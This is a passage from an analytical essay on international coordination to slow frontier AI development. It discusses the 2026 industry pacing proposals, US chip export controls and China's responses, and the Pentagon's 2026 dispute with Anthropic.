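The agreement would protect law-abiding developers against what Belfield calls a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI projects with lax rules. Members would refuse to sell chips to such a country. Belfield argues that it could not rely on stockpiled chips for long, because newer generations soon make them uncompetitive.

Members of Belfield's proposed agency would regulate frontier training without necessarily slowing it, so one compliant project could still overtake another. He also proposes that the United States and its allies pool their money in a single frontier project. A foreign developer could then follow every rule and receive every chip it ordered, yet still be overtaken by the coalition that supplied the chips. Belfield expects the agency to start without China, but he notes that the agreement would offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the US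 controls at the time did not.

It could also take a long time to set up. The International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model for inspections. A project that stopped this year would need protection from its rivals much sooner than that.

### Benefits for members

O'Keefe would apply common safety standards only to models that tests show to be dangerous, and would leave the rest to each country. His main addition is benefit sharing, in which the states that gain most from AI contribute to programmes for the others, especially poorer countries. The benefits might be cheap access to AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity for running them, training or cash. He wants the recipients to take the lead in saying which benefits would appeal to them.

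A benefit that a project receives only if it complies adds to the left side of the formula. In the first example, where rivals are free to race, a benefit worth a little over 7 would be enough to make the project comply.

The form of the benefit matters a lot because, as O'Keefe warns, a member could leave the agreement and keep any chips and model weights it had received. Suppose the benefit is a shipment of chips that raises w, the project's chance of escaping a cutoff, from 0.3 to 0.5. The left side drops from 53 to 35, so the shipment would have to be worth more than 25 to make the project comply. Capacity in a data centre that the coalition controls doesn't raise w, because the coalition can switch it off, but this also means the project has to trust the coalition not to do so.

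### Stopping everyone at once

MIRI's draft agreement deals most directly with the risk that rivals overtake a project that complies, because every member would have to stop advancing towards superintelligence. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for some well-known open models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list. The draft also bans developers from adding more than 10²³ operations of training to older models.

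Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) must be in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 16 of them would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A secret cluster below the size limit therefore poses little threat to a complying project, at least at first.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken that protection, which is one reason Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances general AI. They acknowledge that such bans are normally a bad idea and would exempt safe, specialised work such as self-driving cars.

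The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement. Only countries that joined could own AI chips or the means to make them. Because any country could join, this exclusion would be coercion rather than denial. Countries that kept developing superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and eventually efforts to disrupt their work.

The drawback is that members would have to give up a lot for a long time. Restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving problems in controlling AI and governments had dealt with other dangers such as misuse. Over that time, even a small yearly chance of a secret project adds up to a large one. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that somebody is cheating against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence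 themselves.

### What the AI companies have proposed

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later recorded 1,324. The signers included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes the letter's argument that no company or country can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma.

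The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026), and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter therefore did not lower r, although it showed that many people inside the companies understood the problem.

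Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September. He wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He argued that slowing down together would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

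The evaluators matter to this plan because a company will slow down more readily if someone independent can confirm that its competitors have too. But Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even for the sake of safety.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call. But he added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little to protect a project that had stopped training, because its rivals could use their unreleased models to speed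 up their own research.

The American and Chinese governments both reacted badly. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook". China had a practical reason to object, because a Chinese developer that slowed down under the plan would fall further behind and still not get advanced chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to those chips and to chipmaking equipment, and insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States.

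Part of the plan has since gone ahead. Six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* ("Anthropic slows model development and asks for a law"). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, evaluators may report on a company's safety practices and still miss work that would worry a competitor.

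In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company had also begun waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on later ones, except for safety work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI") reports that he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

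A company worried about r would behave roughly like this, accepting a short wait alone and asking for a much longer one only if its competitors have to wait too. So might a company that wanted credit for caution without giving up much, so the behaviour is only weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. The training delay is more substantial, because if the company were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would use up half its lead.

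There is little sign that the delay has slowed every competitor. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, though releases are only a rough guide to how fast a company is training its next model. A law would solve more of the problem than voluntary delays, at least among American companies. According to Punto Informatico, the incoming Congress's Democratic majority makes such a law more likely, but Trump could veto it.

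### Paying projects that threaten to race

Sharing benefits with projects that hold back could encourage others to look dangerous. Suppose there are ten projects like the one in the first example. Two are in close races and need a benefit of 8 to comply, while the other eight would comply without one. The coalition cannot observe how close each race is, so all ten have a reason to say they are about to be overtaken. If the coalition gives the benefit to all ten, it gives away 80 when 16 would have been enough. A developer with no serious plans might even start a frontier project to get the benefit for stopping.

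O'Keefe's proposal avoids some of this because countries would receive benefits for joining and following the rules, whether or not they had a frontier project, so they would gain nothing extra by starting one. But such benefits cost more in total, and they may be too small to influence the few projects that could win a race.

Restraining rivals gives projects less reason to exaggerate, because nobody receives a payment that a threat could increase. A common limit also reduces what projects lose by complying, especially in close races. A coalition would therefore do better to restrain leading developers through common limits and use benefits mainly to persuade other countries to support those limits.

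### Why a leader might refuse

A project close to a decisive advantage may care more about winning than about its safety from rivals. If v were 40 instead of 20 in the first example, holding the rivals to the limit would reduce what the project loses by complying from 80 to 48, and it would still stop. If v were 50, it would lose 58 by complying even with the rivals restrained, so it would race. A share of the benefits would have to be worth more than 5 to make it stop, and a leading project that expects to dominate the world economy is unlikely to settle for a small share.

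Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead under their agreement, and that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign it. They argue that winning the race is worth far less than it seems if it could destroy the winner. Suppose a leader expects to gain 50 from success but sees a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 1,000. Its expected gain is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55, so it would want to stop even without a threat, provided that its rivals stopped too.

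That persuades only leaders who believe in the danger. Amodei evidently does, since he wants to slow down, but he rejects a full pause because he thinks developers can build AI safely and must not let authoritarian states build it first. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he thinks mostly about the benefits of winning. A coalition cannot change v by improving its promises, so it may need to convince leaders of the risk before it can offer them a bargain.

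A slowdown that affects everyone equally preserves the leader's position, which makes it easier for the leader to accept but may lead rivals to distrust it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that large developers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, but a newcomer that reached the frontier would face rules that the present leaders did not face as they grew.

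The choice of which models a waiting period covers could somewhat shift the balance between the leader and its followers. Anthropic's rule covers new models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same test, a follower could immediately use a new model that only matched the leader's, while the leader would have to wait before using anything better. That would narrow the leader's advantage over time and make the rule more attractive to everyone else. A leader that wanted to preserve its position would prefer a rule that made every developer wait.

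### When one member is unreliable

A coalition's promise to restrain a project's rivals could fail because of a single member. Suppose five rivals have accepted the limit, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of breaking it and overtaking the project. The chance that at least one does so is 9.6 per cent, close to the r of 0.1 in the first example. If one of the five instead has a 45 per cent chance, r rises to 0.49 and the project would lose more than 59 by complying, so it races.

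A coalition can still tolerate a fair amount of unreliability. If the other four each had a 2 per cent chance of overtaking the project, it would comply as long as the fifth's chance was below about 36 per cent. Members that cannot realistically reach the frontier hardly affect r, however badly they enforce the rules, unless they pass chips to someone who can.

The chip supply chain also helps protect a complying project. One disloyal supplier can cut off the project's chips, but it cannot equip a rival alone, because the rival needs logic dies, memory and packaging. The main exception is a country that already has many finished chips, which it could use or resell. China might eventually make every component at home, and O'Keefe thinks his coalition would then be much weaker unless it admitted China.

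An unreliable member is probably most dangerous if it is also the strongest. O'Keefe worries that governments may go easy on their own leading companies, or develop frontier AI themselves and exempt it from the rules. Other members can expel a small country and cut off its chips, but they could hardly do that to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. He suggests procedures to discourage powerful members from acting unilaterally, but doesn't specify what the procedures would be.

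The strongest member's promises of access may also change with its government. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that divided countries into three groups with different access to advanced AI chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). By 8 May the Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule, and it announced the repeal two days before the compliance date. Countries that had planned around their place in the system had to start negotiating again.

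A coalition could reduce the damage from an unreliable member by letting a complying project resume work as soon as inspectors confirmed that a rival had broken the limit. The project would still lose some time, but less than if it had to wait for the coalition to stop the rival. If this cut R from 80 to 40, then with an r of 0.5 the project would lose only 40 by complying, and it would stop even though its rivals were as unreliable as before.

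A clause that releases projects from the limit when a rival violates it would make the agreement easier to break up. One false accusation could release every project at once, and a project that wanted to race would have a reason to make one. The coalition would need a second, independent check before it released anyone. It could also let complying projects resume training only up to the size of the rival's confirmed run, so that one violation would raise the limit without ending it.

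## What recent supply pressure on AI developers has shown

No government has yet publicly offered an AI project a guaranteed chip supply in return for keeping to a named limit, but governments have put heavy pressure on the supplies that AI developers need. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, and China has restricted exports of minerals that American chipmakers and weapons makers need. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with action that could have cut it off from its cloud providers. The important facts in each episode are what the coercer demanded, what it said compliance would bring, whether the target believed it, and what the target did.

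For the main American measures, the table lists what China or a Chinese buyer could do to escape the restriction.

| Released | Measure | Way to avoid or end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | None stated |
| October 2023 | Limits on more chips, more machines and more countries | None stated |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, and many more blacklisted Chinese firms | None stated |
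| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20 chip | None stated at the time |
| September 2025 | Blacklist extended to firms at least half owned by listed companies | None stated, but Washington later suspended it as part of a truce |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 licences, where refusal had been the rule | Buyers screen their users, among other conditions |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips going to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Rent less than a set amount of computing power |

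### Rules without a demand

BIS released the first chip rules on 7 October 2022. According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), BIS said the rules would restrict China's ability to build advanced weapons, make faster military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A Chinese developer could not have satisfied that aim by changing its behaviour, and the rules contained no demands or assurances for developers.

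The 2022 limit depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800, for Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS switched to a measure based on performance density, a chip's processing power relative to its size, and those sales stopped. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" of chips below the new limit that might still "contravene the original intention of the rule". Sellers had to notify BIS before exporting them, and BIS could restrict them later. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rules, and the government restricted it in 2025. Each time, Nvidia was able to sell chips that met the limit to Chinese customers for a year or two.

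One part of the October 2022 package contained a condition. BIS officials visit foreign companies to check that they use American goods as they said they would. Under a policy issued with the new rules, if a foreign government blocked such a check for 60 days, BIS would move to put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, it would move to put the company on the Entity List, its main export blacklist. A successful check could get a company off the Unverified List. China's Commerce Ministry let checks go ahead, and in December 2022 BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List.

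Much less was at stake than access to the best AI chips, and allowing an inspection is a small concession. But the policy had a clear demand, a deadline and a way out, and China complied.

### The ban and release of the H20

In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, which effectively stopped the sales. The H20 was useful mainly for running trained models. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls, explains that supporters of the ban saw it as the last chokepoint in AI hardware. The government announced no condition for lifting the ban. In July it told Nvidia it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales.

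Nvidia reported in a securities filing that April that the government's stated reason for the ban was the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Officials described the ban as a bargaining tool only after the reversal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked its release to Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. If they were right, the ban had become a coercive threat, but Chinese AI developers could not meet its condition because they do not export magnets. Lutnick also said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Hearing this, a Chinese official would naturally suspect that the United States was restoring supply to prepare for its next threat.

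Within weeks, China's internet regulator had raised the alleged backdoors in the H20, and officials were discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the ban began. After the release, its finance chief, Colette Kress, reported sales of about $50 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). Slow licensing and competition from Chinese chips may have contributed to the fall, along with distrust.

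### The opening for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved customers in China. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) took effect on 15 January and covers chips that score below 21,000 on BIS's scale of total processing performance (TPP) and have memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences for such chips, but under the rule it would consider each application.

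Some of the conditions depend on the buyer, which must screen its own customers, prevent unauthorised remote access and not use the chips for forbidden military purposes. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of each shipment. An honest company could meet these demands and largely prove that it had.

Other conditions are outside the buyer's control. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. As American customers move to newer chips, that ceiling will rise more slowly whatever Chinese buyers do. Even if every condition is met, BIS may still refuse the application. The rule also does not limit what a buyer may train, so it does not make supply depend on avoiding dangerous AI development.

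Beijing then resisted the offer. By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200 chips, but none had arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval* reports that companies told Nvidia they could not go through with orders they had placed. Trump said China "chose not to" approve the purchases because "they want to develop their own".

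Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Several big internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, but around 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China but gave no reason.

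The companies that placed orders evidently wanted the chips, while their government preferred to limit its dependence on the United States. An assurance given to a company may therefore fail because its government does not want the company to rely on it.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese developers could not legally import the best American chips, but they could rent them in other countries. BIS moved to restrict these rentals on 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. The two presidents met in Shenzhen the same day.

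A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed may need new authorisation if their use changes. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file monthly reports.

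The threshold equals the peak power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a modest service or small experiments, but far too few to train a frontier model.

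Data-centre operators know fairly well what the rule demands. They must find out who owns their customers, and those already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. But A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out that the duty on existing operators applies to a "significant volume" of computing, an important term that BIS has not defined.

The Chinese developers who rent from them have no comparable choice. Renting computing power abroad had been legal, yet a developer that did so instead of buying smuggled chips has now lost much of its access. Such a developer might reasonably raise its estimate of q, the chance of being cut off despite complying.

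China said the rule broke an understanding between the two leaders. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which the United States held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. American officials had complained earlier in November that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly. Because the bargain was tacit, each government could believe that the other had broken it first.

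The politics behind the rule also gave China reason to doubt American promises, because a promise by one department may not bind another, as in a coalition. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, although BIS belongs to the Commerce Department. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. He was reinstated on 23 November with Trump's help. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

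China had seen similar timing before. In May 2025, a day after the two governments announced a tariff truce in Geneva, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere "risks violating" American rules, in the words of Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). China's Commerce Ministry called the warning "unilateral bullying", according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. That September, two weeks after trade talks in Madrid, BIS extended its blacklist to companies' subsidiaries. This sequence could reflect a plan to keep tightening controls or just poor coordination, and officials in Beijing would have trouble telling which.

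Trump and Xi had three chances to agree on chip supply, when they met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The September meeting produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, also lists a tariff framework and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027, but no agreement on chip supply. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chip controls.

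### China's response in figures

Nvidia's revenue from China rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, according to a table published by Asianet Newsable. China's share of Nvidia's total revenue fell from 26 per cent to 13 per cent over the same period because sales elsewhere grew even faster, so that decline does not show a retreat from American chips. The share fell further, to 7.6 per cent, in the first nine months of 2025. The clearer evidence of refusal comes from the H20 and H200, when Beijing discouraged or blocked purchases that Washington had permitted.

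China's domestic chip output is harder to measure. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Press reports that September said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. Kessler was defending the controls and the later figure is only a plan, so neither establishes how many working chips China now makes. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that DeepSeek intends to train its next model, due in 2027, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950. Other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's software for training.

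Rented chips filled much of the gap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated before the November rule that remote access to chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and nearly a third by the end of 2027. Smuggled chips would supply another 7 per cent. Chips that Washington was trying to keep from China would therefore provide about two-fifths of the 2027 total.

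If the rule removed the entire rented third of China's expected computing power and nothing replaced it, China would be set back about seven months, assuming its total doubles each year. The actual effect will probably be smaller, because some operators may get licences and others may evade the rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, nevertheless said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

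Investors expected the rule to help Chinese chipmakers and hurt Chinese AI developers. On 17 November shares in the developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 per cent, while Semiconductor Manufacturing International, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 per cent. If they are right, a restriction that hurts developers now may also speed up the work that would make China less dependent on foreign supply.

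### Failed coercion or deliberate denial

Critics think the controls led China to seek independence. The 2025 Cairo Review essay argues that they cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked restrictions on minerals and blocked cooperation on AI safety, while DeepSeek and Huawei kept advancing. It also warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI using chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not. Such a move would be a particularly serious form of desperate grab.

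What happened to the H20 and H200 fits the critics' account, but China was pursuing its own chips before the American controls began. Beijing set up a large state fund for the industry in 2014 and published targets for self-sufficiency the following year. The controls may have made that goal more urgent, and they gave officials a good argument against companies that would rather have kept buying from Nvidia.

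Defenders of the controls reply that they were meant to deny capability, so the lack of an assurance is not a failure. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its October 2023 rules as reinforcing limits on China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. On this view, the controls should be judged by how much less computing power China has than it would have had without them. Heavy renting, smuggling and Lau's complaint all suggest that the controls have hindered Chinese developers at least somewhat.

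Denial explains the rules of 2022 to 2024 and the November 2026 rule well, but it does not easily explain why Washington allowed sales of the H20 in return for a share of the revenue, or why it opened sales of the H200. Kessler said the H200 decision would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", a commercial aim. By then American policy combined denial, bargaining and the pursuit of market share, and a Chinese company could not tell which of these would determine whether its next order went through.

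US chip export controls have not tested whether pairing a threat with an assurance would restrain an AI project. Washington never told a Chinese developer that it would keep its supply of chips if it stayed below a training limit, so continued development under the controls is not evidence that developers would reject such an offer. The controls provide better evidence of the obstacles a future offer would face, including four years of changing rules and a Chinese government that now blocks some of the chips Washington is willing to sell.

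### China's controls on minerals

China has used its own chokepoints against the United States. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), and is the leading producer of germanium. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use all three. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of these minerals to American buyers. Like the American rules, the ban did not specify a concession that would end it, and the United States did not relax its chip controls in response.

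In April 2025 China began requiring licences for seven rare-earth elements. On 9 October, less than two weeks after the American rule on subsidiaries, it announced much broader controls. China had already promised to defend its interests against that rule, as BOL's *China acusa EUA de ampliar sanções e ameaçar cadeias globais* ("China accuses the US of widening sanctions and threatening global chains", 2025) reports.

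Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. China suspended the October controls for a year and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the subsidiaries rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 and may extend the suspension.

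The truce between the United States and China was much closer to a paired threat and assurance. Each government named the measure it would suspend and when the suspension would end, and could restore that measure if the other cheated. Washington could also meet China's request with a single rule. China's pressure was better at winning a pause in a recent measure than at reversing the main policy, since the older chip controls stayed in place. The truce also included tariff cuts, and nobody can say how much China's pressure over minerals contributed on its own.

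On 24 November 2026, only a week after threatening countermeasures over the data-centre rule, China's Commerce Ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban until 27 January 2027. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the general licence requirement and a separate ban on exports to American military users remained in force. Earlier that month, China had also extended its pause on the October rare-earth controls to 10 January, when the trade truce ends.

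China's restraint made its promise more believable but weakened its threat. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in a syndicated report carried by NDTV that Beijing had an incentive to preserve its relationship with Trump because divisions within his administration were driving the latest curbs. Restraint did not bring immediate relief. The day after China extended the suspension of its export ban, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on several trading partners, including 20 per cent on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

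The new suspension is also much shorter than the old one. If each two-month suspension had a 90 per cent chance of renewal, supply would have a 59 per cent chance of lasting a full year. An American manufacturer would be unwise to rely on that, and the United States has been looking for other suppliers while the trade continues, as China did with chips.

American buyers have not received everything they expected either. Rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said China now carries out its promises "step by step". This gradual approach protects China if Washington breaks its word, but slow deliveries look like cheating to the other side, and they gave American officials a grievance shortly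 before the November rule.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government has also put pressure on an AI company at home. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to agree.

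The Pentagon threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract and designate the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused the demand. That label is intended for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Officials also threatened to force the company to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. The demand and the deadline were clear, and complying would presumably have kept the contract and avoided the label.

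Amodei refused the day before the deadline, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He objected mainly to the demand itself and did not argue that the Pentagon would punish Anthropic even if it gave in. In the formula, his refusal reflects a high v, the value of going ahead, more than a high q, so a better assurance would probably have changed little.

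On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do commercial business with the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so Hegseth's order, read literally, would have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing power. In less than a week, a dispute over two contract clauses had become a threat to the whole company. Within hours of the order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

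The formal designation in early March was narrower. Anthropic said it applied only to the use of Claude in work on military contracts, and the cloud companies continued to offer Claude to their other customers. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation that rested on a different law.

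Anthropic's October prospectus still listed Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its suppliers of computing power. The courts gave the company only partial protection, but it got its first ruling within three weeks of suing. Chinese developers that lost access to rented chips in November are unlikely to get similar help, because court review of export controls is limited.
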